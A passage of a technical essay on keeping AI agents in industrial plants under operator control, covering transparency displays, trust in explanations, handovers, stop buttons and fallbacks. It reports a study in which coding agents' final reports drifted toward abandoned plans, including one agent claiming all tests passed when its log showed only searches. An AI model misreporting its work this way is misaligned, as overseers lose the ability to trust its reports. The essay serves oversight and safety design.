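The scheme makes a good checklist, but researchers dispute whether it improves performance. Chen, Barnes and colleagues wrote that task performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the same line of research and judged the scheme unvalidated. Designers had put different information at the same level in different experiments, effects on workload were mostly absent, and effects on situation awareness were sparse and weak. Results for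 task performance and trust were better, but didn't improve reliably from one level to the next.

### Transparency experiments in control rooms

The most relevant evidence comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The first two examined controllers, interlocks, protections and other automation that works on individual parts of the plant. They compared conventional displays with ones that showed the automation's activity, much of it next to the equipment concerned, and added spoken messages.

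A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), also reports that crews with the more transparent displays responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. Their self-rated situation awareness rose only in the second experiment, when the messages included both what equipment had failed and why.

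The first experiment may be weaker support than this suggests. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments at Halden that are probably the same ones. In the first, the researchers found no clear effect on the joint performance of crew and automation, a result that pointed them to specific changes in the display. They found a clear effect in the second.

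The automation in the third experiment is closer to an AI agent that runs a unit. It carried out the procedures for starting the reactor from cold, and special displays showed its past, current and upcoming actions and any alerts. Crews with these displays did no better on goal achievement, self-rated performance, situation awareness or workload than crews who had to infer the automation's progress from the process readings. They also detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Skraaning and colleagues interpret this as transparency overloading operators and distracting them from their main tasks.

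The failure may have had other causes. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, and that the experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. But the result should still worry anyone who plans to give an agent its own screen, because an operator reading about the agent isn't looking at the reactor.

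Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 suitable experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Transparency tended to help people who had to respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it and step in, and only two experiments found that it increased workload. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness; some found improvements and others found none. In one experiment, people took longer to respond to the agent's plans. Twelve used students or other non-experts, about half had military settings, and the only nuclear study was Skraaning and Jamieson's.

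Research on AI has added less evidence than one might hope. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, looked for empirical studies of AI systems with their intended users and kept only 13 of 481 search results. The nuclear experiments give fair support to showing an agent's activity beside the valve when it moves a single cooling valve, but they don't yet support many conclusions about an agent that coordinates a whole gas unit.

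### Do explanations produce appropriate trust?

The argument that explanations will lead operators to trust an agent appropriately has three premises:

1. The explanation reflects what drove the action.
2. The operator can check it.
3. It helps the operator separate good actions from bad ones.

A trained policy has no reasons in words that it could give operators. Engineers can calculate which sensor readings most influenced an action, but the result simplifies what the policy did. If they add a language model to describe the policy's actions, the description is a guess made from outside the policy, however natural it sounds.

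A language-model agent produces text as it works, but its account may not match its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions by software developers. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

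A short summary has to omit most of a long log, so that figure alone isn't damning. It is more troubling that reports drifted toward the agent's original plan when the agent hadn't followed it. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the steps in a report $R$ and calculated the share that also appeared, in the same order, in the plan $P$ and in the log $L$. Writing these shares as $C(R,P)$ and $C(R,L)$, their index is

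$$\text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the actions. Suppose the reactor agent plans to check the water flow, start the spare pump and cut the feed. The control system rejects the pump command, so the agent only checks the flow and cuts the feed. If its report lists all three steps, the index is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, and an operator who reads the report will think the spare pump is running.

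The median index in the study was zero, so reports generally weren't biased toward the plan. But the index tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained only searches through the test files. The measure was coarse because it compared six broad types of action, and all the sessions involved writing software. A plant can catch such errors more easily because its control system can record every command independently of the agent.

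To check an explanation, the operator needs time and a source of evidence other than the agent. If the agent blames a weak pump, the operator can look at the pump's pressure or radio a colleague outside. If the agent's thermometer is drifting, the control room screen will show the same wrong reading when it uses that thermometer, so the safety system's separate thermometer is a better check. People may also overestimate how thoroughly they have checked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

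*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) is the classic evidence against the third premise. In the study, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and didn't improve joint performance over AI help without explanations. The AI systems were primitive by current standards and the tasks weren't industrial, but a more fluent system could well make the problem worse.

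A little probability shows why. Let $s$ be some sign that an action is right, such as a convincing explanation. The sign changes the odds that the action is right as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the reactor agent's diagnoses are right 90% of the time. Its fluent explanation convinces the operator in 95% of the right cases and 90% of the wrong ones. The pump's pressure reading matches the diagnosis in 95% of the right cases but only 20% of the wrong ones.

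| Sign | Chance the diagnosis is right if the sign is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 90.5% | 82% |
| Pressure gauge agrees | 97.7% | 36% |

A convincing explanation from the agent hardly changes the odds that the agent is right, but it may make the operator much more confident. Checking the gauge gives far better evidence.

An explanation can pass this test if it shows operators something they know how to judge. In the clearest recent example, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimizes the routes of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic the agent treated as relevant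 and also showed Falcon's planned routes.

Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. The explanation helped them because it revealed a mistake they could recognize from their own work. Falcon, the more capable agent, was harder to understand through the display. One controller called its joint plans "a lot to interpret", although the controllers valued seeing complete plans.

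The study is preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't give the number of controllers, and they had no comparison group without the displays, so they can't say how much the displays improved judgment. They found that showing how an agent worked could lower trust in it. Controllers could understand an agent and accept that it was safe, but still not trust it because its work fell short of their professional standards. Lower trust is also appropriate in that case.

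### Showing the evidence and its age

The interface can show the readings behind an action instead of a narrative, and let the operator draw the conclusion. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* with 134 industrial managers. Some used a chatbot that retrieved machine signals, alarms and maintenance records, and the others used a dashboard with the same data. Everyone did three tasks of increasing difficulty.

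| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Across the three tasks combined, chatbot and dashboard users did not clearly differ in accuracy or time. Chatbot users were clearly faster only on the easiest task. They were also more accurate on that task, but a supplementary analysis did not confirm the difference. They reported less mental workload than dashboard users, although the gap had more than halved by the hardest task. They were no more willing to act on their tool's information alone, but they were more willing to act once they had verified it with another tool. Participants' self-rated skill with data made no reliable difference.

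On the hardest task, chatbot users found the work less demanding than dashboard users did, but they were no more accurate. That would be worrying in a control room. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a persistent graphical view and evidence that people can verify, which seems right for plants too. But the participants were managers working online with fixed, synthetic data, not operators running a live process. The hardest task also always came last, when dashboard users had the most practice, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

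In a plant, the evidence an agent gives operators should include its age. "Spare pump available" gives no evidence at all. If the agent adds "from a maintenance record six days old", an operator who saw the pump in pieces yesterday has a reason to object. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) make the general point that people and machines contribute different information to a shared task, and that stale or incomplete input from either degrades everything that follows. The six-day-old record is a clear example of stale input. Their model is conceptual, and they haven't tested it.

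The interface should also distinguish an action from its result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. For the reactor, "start command sent at 02:14, no rise in water flow since" is much better than "spare pump started".

### Stating where the agent is weak

Engineers can also tell operators in advance when to doubt the agent. The automation failures listed in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) include automation that works as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for, and automation that hides a component's failure. The reactor agent can fail in both ways, because it was trained on a single product and tends to mask a weak pump.

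A useful notice for this agent might read: "Trained on product A only. Untested with the feed tank below 15%. Has no data on whether the spare pump is available." The operator can learn this in a minute, and it is a better guide to the risk of error than a paragraph on why the agent opened the valve. The notice should appear on the screen when one of these limits applies, because few people will remember a training slide during a night shift.

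Such a notice can list only weaknesses that someone has found, and suppliers have little incentive to make it long. Crews could add cases from the shift log, but operators would still need a way to notice problems that aren't on the list.

### Displays that show physical limits

Ecological interface design builds displays around the physical laws and limits of the process. A conventional control room screen, called a mimic display, shows the tanks and pipes with a reading beside each. An ecological display shows how the readings must relate to each other, so a fault breaks a visible pattern even if no designer foresaw it.

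For the reactor, the main relation is the heat balance. Leaving out small losses and the heat that the flowing chemicals carry,

$$m c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_{\text{reaction}} - Q_{\text{cooling}}$$

where $m$ is the mass in the tank, $c$ is its heat capacity, $T$ is the temperature and the $Q$ terms are the heat released by the reaction and removed by the water. At a steady 80°C the two must be equal. Suppose both are 1,000 kilowatts, and that cooling is proportional to valve opening. With the valve 40% open, the water could remove up to $1{,}000/0.40 = 2{,}500$ kilowatts if the valve opened fully. With a weak pump and the valve at 85%, it could remove only about $1{,}000/0.85 \approx 1{,}180$.

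An ecological display could show these as two bars, one for the heat released and one for the most heat the cooling could remove. While the temperature stays at 80°C, the operator can see the spare cooling capacity shrink from 1,500 kilowatts to about 180. The agent's proposed feed cut would reduce the heat released to about 900 kilowatts and widen the gap a little. Because the bars don't depend on the agent's explanation, which could be fluent but mistaken, the operator can judge the proposal without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

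The display still depends on good sensors, and someone has to model the process well enough to draw it, which is much harder for a whole refinery unit than for one tank. It also won't show that a contractor is standing next to the feed line. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues wrote that many laboratory studies had found performance benefits, but the nuclear industry had been slow to adopt the method, partly because it had rarely been tested in representative conditions. Their own experiment used six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator to compare ecological and mimic displays. That is the right kind of test, but it was small and didn't include an AI agent.

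### Trying the agent in a simulator

Displays help an operator judge the agent's current action, but operators build a mental model of the agent largely by watching it in many situations. Procter and colleagues saw this in their sessions, where one controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent as it repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Operators could watch an agent in many situations, including ones where it fails, before it controls a live valve.

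Instructors can also use a simulator to test how well operators understand the agent. The instructor pauses a scenario, asks the operator what the agent will do next, and then lets it run. An operator who correctly predicts 18 of 20 routine moves, but only one of five when a thermometer is drifting, knows the agent well in ordinary conditions and needs practice with bad readings. This test is a better measure than asking operators whether the agent's explanations were clear, because people can find an explanation clear and still be unable to predict what the agent will do.

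These sessions should also include faults that the agent masks. Skraaning describes a small laboratory at Halden that tests operators one at a time on such faults and looks for ways to help them. Some of what operators have learned about the agent can stop being true when it is retrained, so they need to try each new version before it takes over the valve.

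## Handing control between agent and operator

An operator can take control of the reactor's cooling valve from the agent with one click. From then on, the control system accepts the operator's commands for that valve and rejects the agent's. The operator may need several more minutes to find out why the valve is 95% open, and it may stay unclear all night who is supposed to be watching the pump.

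Handover is the transfer of control between agent and operator, in either direction, along with knowledge of what the process is doing and responsibility for keeping it on track. Problems arise when one of these transfers later than the others. An operator who has control of a valve but doesn't know that a pump is failing may start closing the valve because the tank is at 80°C and the valve looks too far open. An operator who knows about the pump but is still locked out of the valve can't adjust it. If responsibility transfers late, the operator may leave the water flow to the agent, even though engineers set the agent to stop monitoring after any takeover.

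### A shift handover at Texas City

Plant operators already hand over control to each other at every shift change. The UK safety regulator, HSE, divides a shift handover into preparation by the outgoing crew, an exchange of information, and cross-checking by the incoming crew as it takes responsibility. It recommends doing this face to face, in speech and in writing, and basing it on what the incoming crew needs to know.

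The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people, followed a shift change in which very little information was passed on. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the night lead operator began the start-up of a unit by filling a 170-foot distillation tower and its associated equipment. The crew then stopped, leaving the day shift to finish. The written procedure covered only an uninterrupted start-up, and the lead operator hadn't recorded which steps were complete.

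The lead operator left about an hour early, after briefly describing the work to the supervisor and the night board operator. The logbook entry read, "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the unit, raff was the liquid feed, and to pack equipment meant to fill it. The day board operator concluded that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. The night board operator, who hadn't done the filling, handed over in person but could add little.

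The day crew resumed the start-up and pumped more liquid into the tower while its outlet valve was closed. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high. The level gauge, which could measure only near the bottom, showed 78% and falling.

Like the logbook, the division of responsibility was unclear. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late, did no handover with the night crew, and left mid-morning for a family emergency with no experienced replacement. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* also found that it was unclear who was supervising the start-up. Reliable Plant quotes a CSB statement that BP had no policy for effective shift communication.

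The day operator controlled the unit for hours with a poor idea of what was in it, and the same could happen to someone who takes over from an agent. A good handover might not have prevented the explosion, though, because the level gauge was wrong and a separate high-level alarm had failed.

An agent can improve on that logbook because software can record every completed step automatically. But HSE expects both people to take joint responsibility for a handover, and software can't, so the plant has to name a person for the agent's side, perhaps the engineer on call. An agent that has to hand over suddenly also gets no preparation period, so its handover message must always be up to date.

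### Who starts a handover

Shift changes happen at a known hour. Handovers with an agent are more varied, as these examples from the reactor show.

| Started by | Control goes to | Planned | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | An hour of manual practice | A valve movement looks wrong |
| Operator | Agent | Maintenance has ended | The operator has too much to do in an upset |
| Agent | Operator | The plant is about to change product | Spare cooling is nearly used up |
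| Agent | Agent | An offer to resume after a repair | An offer to help a busy operator |
| Control system | Fallback | A software update | The agent's computer crashes |

The agent may offer to take control, but the operator should have to accept before it does. If an agent could take back control of a valve on its own, the operator could never be sure of staying in control of it.

The hardest handover is probably an unplanned one that the agent starts, because the process is already in trouble and the operator may be thinking about something else. Operators should also practice unplanned handovers to the agent, since people in Lee and Moray's pasteurizer experiment rarely made them when needed.

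### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 requires

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, meaning an authorized person or another external agent, intervene in an AI system's functioning. To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

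An agent fails the first condition if it has an off-switch but no useful display, and the second if its software ignores commands while it is planning, however good its display is. ISO/IEC calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state in which it can't receive or execute feasible instructions, and lists lost communication among the causes. A plant can avoid relying on the agent to hand over control by having the control system stop accepting the agent's commands.

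The specification describes a transfer of control as a handover of control points, the places where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. One controller releases a set of points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation. For the reactor, the cooling valve, the feed valve and the spare pump would be separate control points, and a handover should specify which ones it covers.

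This vocabulary is useful, but the definition of transfer covers only command of the equipment. An operator could receive every control point correctly and still be as badly informed as the day shift at Texas City. ISO/IEC covers information separately, in the condition about showing the system's state. It also deliberately leaves open who is in charge, which a plant has to decide.

### From detection to a response in the process

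A handover that the agent starts has six steps. Software detects that the agent is near a limit and sends an alert, which the operator has to notice. The operator then finds out what the process is doing and what the agent has already tried, decides what to do, and acts, for example by starting the spare pump. Finally, the process has to respond, and a hot tank takes time to cool after the water flow increases.

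If $t_{\text{limit}}$ is the time between the alert and a shutdown, the handover succeeds only when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{orient}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{process}} < t_{\text{limit}}$$

Earlier detection makes $t_{\text{limit}}$ longer, although detection isn't on the left-hand side. The control system can log when the operator clicks to take control, but ending the measurement there would be a mistake, because the decision, the action and the response of the process may all come later.

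### What driving studies show

Most research on the timing of handovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In several studies that the review compares, drivers made their first deliberate steering or braking input after an average of 2.65 seconds. The total time that researchers recommended giving them left another 6 seconds on average, so drivers needed most of the time after taking over.

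In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the same team, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, studied that remaining time in a simulator. They had 57 people take over at 100 km/h, seven seconds before they would reach a crash blocking the lane. Everyone avoided a collision. Drivers who had more time left after taking over generally braked and steered less sharply, and the benefit leveled off at 5 to 6 seconds.

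The leveling off is weaker evidence than it looks. Every driver got the same seven seconds, so those with six seconds left were the ones who reacted within about one. They may have been better drivers or faced easier traffic at that moment. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of 10 spare seconds, and drivers generally said they wanted more than seven seconds in total.

Driving research clearly shows that taking over quickly is different from taking over well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point to earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that their analysis of 129 studies measured how long people took, not how well they drove, and that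 averages hide the slowest individuals, who are the ones likely to crash. A plant that records only how quickly operators click the takeover button would have the same two problems.

Takeover times measured in driving don't apply directly to a plant. A driver can see the stopped car ahead, knows roughly what to do and feels the car respond at once. A reactor operator has to infer from trends that a pump is weak, may need a colleague outside to check it, and then has to wait for the tank to cool. A distillation column can take hours to settle. However, plant operators usually have minutes to respond and a safety system as backup, while a driver may have only the brakes.

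A plant therefore has to time its own crews, from the alert to the recovery of the process, and design for the slow ones. The 2019 meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover earlier in the same experiment, which suggests that simulator drills could help plant operators.

### When the agent hides the fault

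The reactor shows how a plant can have an alarm, a competent crew and a willing agent, and still run out of time. As before, the agent masks the weakening cooling pump until the valve reaches 100%. This time the temperature then rises by 1.5°C a minute, faster than in the earlier examples. The alarm at 88°C comes after

$$\frac{88-80}{1.5} = 5.33 \text{ minutes, or 5 min 20 s}$$

and the safety system shuts the reactor down at 95°C, after 10 minutes. That leaves 4 minutes 40 seconds. In simulator drills, suppose the crew needs 6 minutes:

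| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 20 s |
| Get oriented | 2 min |
| Decide | 40 s |
| Check that the spare pump is clear and start it | 1 min 30 s |
| Wait for the temperature to stop rising | 1 min 30 s |

The crew is 80 seconds too slow, and better explanations from the agent can't close that gap by themselves. Even if a perfect message cut the time for getting oriented from 2 minutes to 45 seconds, the crew would still need 4 minutes 45 seconds and miss the shutdown by five seconds. Cutting the feed first and diagnosing afterward would save some time and is worth drilling, but the plant loses product whenever the alarm is false.

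The alarm is late because it watches the temperature, which the agent is holding steady. A trigger based on spare cooling capacity, as shown by the valve position, would come much sooner. If the valve is opening at $r$ percentage points a minute and is now at $v$ percent, the time left before shutdown is about

$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{100 - v}{r} + 10$$

With the valve opening by half a point a minute, as in the earlier example, the possible triggers compare like this:

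| Trigger for the handover | Time before shutdown | Left over after 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature reaches 88°C | 4 min 40 s | None: 1 min 20 s short |
| Temperature reaches 85°C | 6 min 40 s | 40 s |
| Valve 100% open | 10 min | 4 min |
| Valve 95% open | 20 min | 14 min |
| Valve 85% open | 40 min | 34 min |

A lower temperature alarm would give this crew just enough time, but it would be too late for a crew that took a minute longer. The trigger at 95% leaves time for a slow crew and for a second attempt if the spare pump doesn't start.

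These figures depend on their assumptions. A real temperature rise would probably start more slowly and speed up as the pump got worse. If the pump stops suddenly, the valve position gives no warning, so the plant still needs an alarm on water flow or pump pressure. If the agent can trim the feed as well as open the valve, the trigger has to count both. Otherwise, the agent could trim the feed as far as it can go while the valve position still looked normal.

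An early trigger will also be wrong more often. On hot afternoons, warm cooling water makes the valve open further even when nothing is broken. Suppose this pushes the valve past 85% thirty times a year but past 95% only twice, and the pump fails once in five years. Over those five years, each trigger would produce one real request, but the 85% trigger would also produce 150 false ones and the 95% trigger ten. At \$200 of staff time each, the false requests would cost \$30,000 with the 85% trigger and \$2,000 with the 95% trigger.

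The financial cost of 150 false requests would matter less than their effect on how the crew treats later ones. A review by Liang and colleagues cites a finding that drivers can mistake very early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they then don't respond. An operator who has answered dozens of false requests will reasonably expect the next one to be false too, especially in a control room that already has many alarms.

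The 95% trigger is better here because it gives the crew enough time and about one request in eleven is real. Engineers could improve it by comparing the valve position with what the current feed and water temperature call for, which would remove most of the false requests on hot afternoons. They could also split the request into two stages, as some driving researchers have tried. The operator would get a quiet notice at 85% that the valve is unusually far open, with no action required, and then a request to take over at 95%.

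### Bumpless transfer and the unfinished plan

When the operator takes control of the valve, the switch itself shouldn't disturb the process. Control engineers solved this problem for ordinary controllers long ago with bumpless transfer, in which the controller that takes over starts from the current output so the valve doesn't jump.

McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the basic calculation. When a controller goes from manual to automatic, it sets its starting bias $b$ from the manual output $m_o$, the controller gain $K_c$ and the current gap $e$ between temperature and setpoint:

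$$b = m_o - K_c e$$

Suppose the operator has the valve at 60% by hand, the tank is at 82°C, the setpoint is 80°C and the gain is 5 percentage points per degree. The bias becomes $60 - 5 \times 2 = 50$, so the controller's first output is $50 + 5 \times 2 = 60$, which matches the valve's current position. If the controller had kept an old bias of 40, the valve would have dropped to 50% and reduced the cooling of a tank that was already too hot. Industrial controllers adjust the bias automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes one that calculates its integral term from the current output.

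Engineers use "bumpless transfer" for two slightly different behaviors, and the difference matters to an operator. In one, the setpoint stays at 80°C and the controller gradually brings the tank down to it. In the other, which a pharmaceutical engineer quoted by McMillan sees 99% of the time, the setpoint follows the measured temperature while the loop is in manual. If the tank is at 82°C when the loop returns to automatic, the controller holds it there until someone changes the setpoint back. McMillan considers bumpless transfer essential for every loop and setpoint tracking a choice that depends on the process and the operators.

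A PID controller's memory is a single number that software can recalculate from the valve position. There is no equivalent formula for an agent partway through a plan, because the plan includes completed steps, steps waiting for something, and settings that make sense only because of what was supposed to come next.

The 95% open valve shows how a bumpless transfer can still lead to a disturbance later. The agent was going to start closing the valve as soon as the spare pump came on. The operator takes over smoothly, and the valve stays at 95%. Ten minutes later the spare pump starts at full strength. By the figures used earlier for this reactor, the water can now remove about 2,375 kilowatts from a reaction that gives off 1,000, and the tank chills rapidly.

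The same problem arises with a trained policy, even though it has no written plan. The operator inherits a valve position that suits the moves the policy would have made next, but can't see those moves. When control passes back to the policy, its first command may be far from the current valve position because it has no integral term for the software to recalculate. Engineers can limit how fast the valve may move after a switch, or have the agent adjust only the setpoints of PID loops, which already transfer smoothly.

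### A model handover message

The remedy for an unfinished plan is to pass it on in words. A message for the failing pump might look like this on the operator's screen:

| Heading | Text at 02:14 |
|---|---|
| Request | Take the cooling valve. Start the spare pump. |
| Time left | Valve fully open at 02:24. Alarm about 02:29. Shutdown about 02:34. |
| Reason | Valve 95% open and still opening, tank steady at 80°C. Pump pressure low since 01:10. Likely cause: weak pump. |
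| Already done | Valve opened from 40%. Feed unchanged. Spare pump not started. |
| Still to do | When the spare pump is running, close the valve gradually to about 40% or the tank will overcool. |
| Not known | Whether anyone is working on the spare pump. Last record is six days old. |
| Control now | Agent has the valve until you accept. Operator has the feed and both pumps. |
| If nobody accepts by 02:19 | PID control takes the valve, and feed drops by 30%. |

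The request and the deadline come first because the operator may act before reading further. The deadline is given as a clock time so that it stays correct even if the operator reads the message two minutes late. The pressure reading is included for the operator to cross-check, a task HSE assigns to the person taking over. The "Still to do" line covers what was, along with a list of what was already full, the most important information missing from the Texas City logbook.

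Someone will have to keep this message short, because engineers will want to add confidence scores and trend charts. Each would help somebody, but reading every extra line takes up time that the early trigger gained, so the details can go behind a button.

### Mode confusion and partial handover

Mode confusion occurs when someone believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. An operator might set a valve to 70%, thinking it is in manual mode, and a minute later the agent moves it back. Or the agent might disengage because of a bad sensor, and nobody notices because the PID loop still holds the temperature. The crew then keeps relying on the agent to warn them of pump problems.

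The risk is greatest when only part of the control changes hands. On August 21, 2017, in the Singapore Strait, the captain of the US destroyer John S. McCain ordered the crew to split the helmsman's work between two stations, keeping steering at the first and moving the throttles to the second. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a crew member unintentionally moved the steering as well. The system was in a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against such a transfer. The helmsman thought the ship had lost steering, but it was available at the other station the whole time.

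The transfer also uncoupled the left and right throttles. The NTSB found that the sailor at the second station then reduced only the left one, which made the ship turn faster toward a tanker, and that nobody on the bridge was monitoring this. The ships collided within three minutes of the turn, according to Singapore's Ministry of Transport, and ten sailors died. Professional Mariner reported that the NTSB thought the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The US Navy decided to go back to mechanical controls on its destroyers.

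The McCain had no AI agent, and a crew in a crowded strait has far less time to react than reactor operators do. But the crew's confusion could happen in any control room. They knew a handover was under way but were wrong about which controls it had transferred.

A partial handover on the reactor creates another problem, because the valve and the feed both affect the tank's temperature. Suppose the agent can also trim the feed, and an operator takes over only the valve and opens it to cool the tank before a repair. The agent detects that the tank is cold and raises the feed to warm it, counteracting the operator, even though each action is reasonable on its own. It would be safer to hand over controls that affect the same variable together, or at least to hold any the agent keeps at their current settings.

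Next to each piece of equipment, such as a valve or pump, the screen should show whether the agent or the operator controls it. This display should update only after the control system has confirmed a handover. If someone sends a command to equipment they don't control, the system should visibly reject it. An operator who tried to set a valve to 70% while the agent controlled it would then learn within a second that the command had failed, rather than after the valve had drifted back.

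### Stopping an agent midway

An operator may also want to stop an agent in the middle of a sequence. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agent systems and distinguished interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user also assumes control. They point out that a stop button is effective only if the designers have decided whether the agent aborts an action in progress at once, finishes the current step or undoes what it has done. Their examples are mostly office and programming software, but when an agent controls pumps and valves, the wrong choice can break equipment.

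Here is a sequence for changing over to the spare pump, with the state the plant is in if someone stops the agent after each step:

| Step | If the agent stops here |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the spare pump's inlet valve | Harmless |
| 2. Start the spare pump | It runs against a closed outlet and overheats |
| 3. Open its outlet valve | Both pumps supply water: a good place to stop |
| 4. Close the old pump's outlet valve | The old pump runs against a closed outlet |
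| 5. Stop the old pump | Complete |

Steps 2 and 3 belong together, and so do 4 and 5. ISO/IEC uses the term atomic operation for one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. Engineers could program each pair to come close to this, so that a stop command after step 2 takes effect only after the outlet valve has opened. They can't guarantee it, because a valve may stick, in which case the software should stop the spare pump. The order also matters, because an agent that shut off the old pump before the new one was delivering water would leave the reactor without cooling if anyone stopped it between the two steps.

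The steps can sometimes be undone, and the operator can restart the old pump if it still works. But according to the specification, some side effects can't be reversed, and material processing and manufacturing are areas that need care. For example, switching pumps can't restore product that has already been spoiled by overheating.

A stop button that finishes the current pair of steps will seem slow to an operator who wants everything to stop now. The operator needs a second button that stops everything immediately, for cases where the step itself is dangerous, such as when a mechanic's hand is near the spare pump. The two buttons should look very different.

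### Choosing the fallback

If the agent stops before the operator is ready to take over the reactor, the plant enters a fallback, which is either a simpler control mode or a safe state. Engineers often choose one fallback for all cases, though the right choice depends on why the agent stopped.

| Fallback | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the valve where it is | A brief loss of communication | The pump is weakening, so the tank warms up |
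| PID control at 80°C | A crash of the agent's software | The thermometer is wrong, or the valve is already fully open |
| PID control with less feed | Cooling that is running out | The cooling loss is larger than the cut allows for |
| Controlled shutdown | A cause that nobody understands | The interruption is more dangerous than the fault |

PID control is the default, and plants such as Yokkaichi that keep their conventional controls active can switch to it. If a pump is failing, however, the PID loop will mask the fault just as the agent did.

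ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has unwanted consequences nor leads to them. Holding the valve at 95% is unsafe by this definition, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because the pump is still getting worse. A useful test is whether the fallback can run without help for longer than the slowest crew needs to take over. If the weak pump can remove 800 kilowatts and the reaction gives off 1,000, PID control alone fails that test. A 30% feed cut lowers the heat to roughly 700 kilowatts and passes, until the pump loses another eighth of its capacity.

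### Returning control to the agent

The operator can choose a quiet moment to hand the valve back to the agent, but must also pass on what the agent needs to know. The operator may have learned that the spare pump delivers less than its rating, or may be keeping the feed low to protect a contractor. If the agent resumes without this information, it may undo a precaution. The operator should be able to enter such limits in the control system, which enforces them even if the agent's software does not take them into account.

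Before accepting the switch, the operator could check the agent's first planned action. If the tank is at 80°C with a healthy pump and the agent would immediately open the valve by 20 points, something is wrong. The agent may be using an old sensor reading, for example. This check takes a few seconds and catches outdated data before the agent moves the valve.

The conditions for returning control to the agent also have to differ from the conditions for handing it to the operator. An agent that requests a handover at 95% valve opening and offers to resume at 94% could pass control back and forth repeatedly, and each switch could cause confusion. On the McCain, during the attempt to regain control, an accidental rudder movement from a third steering station delayed the turn away from the tanker. For the reactor, the agent might offer to resume only after the valve has stayed below 60% for half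 an hour and someone has recorded the cause of the fault.

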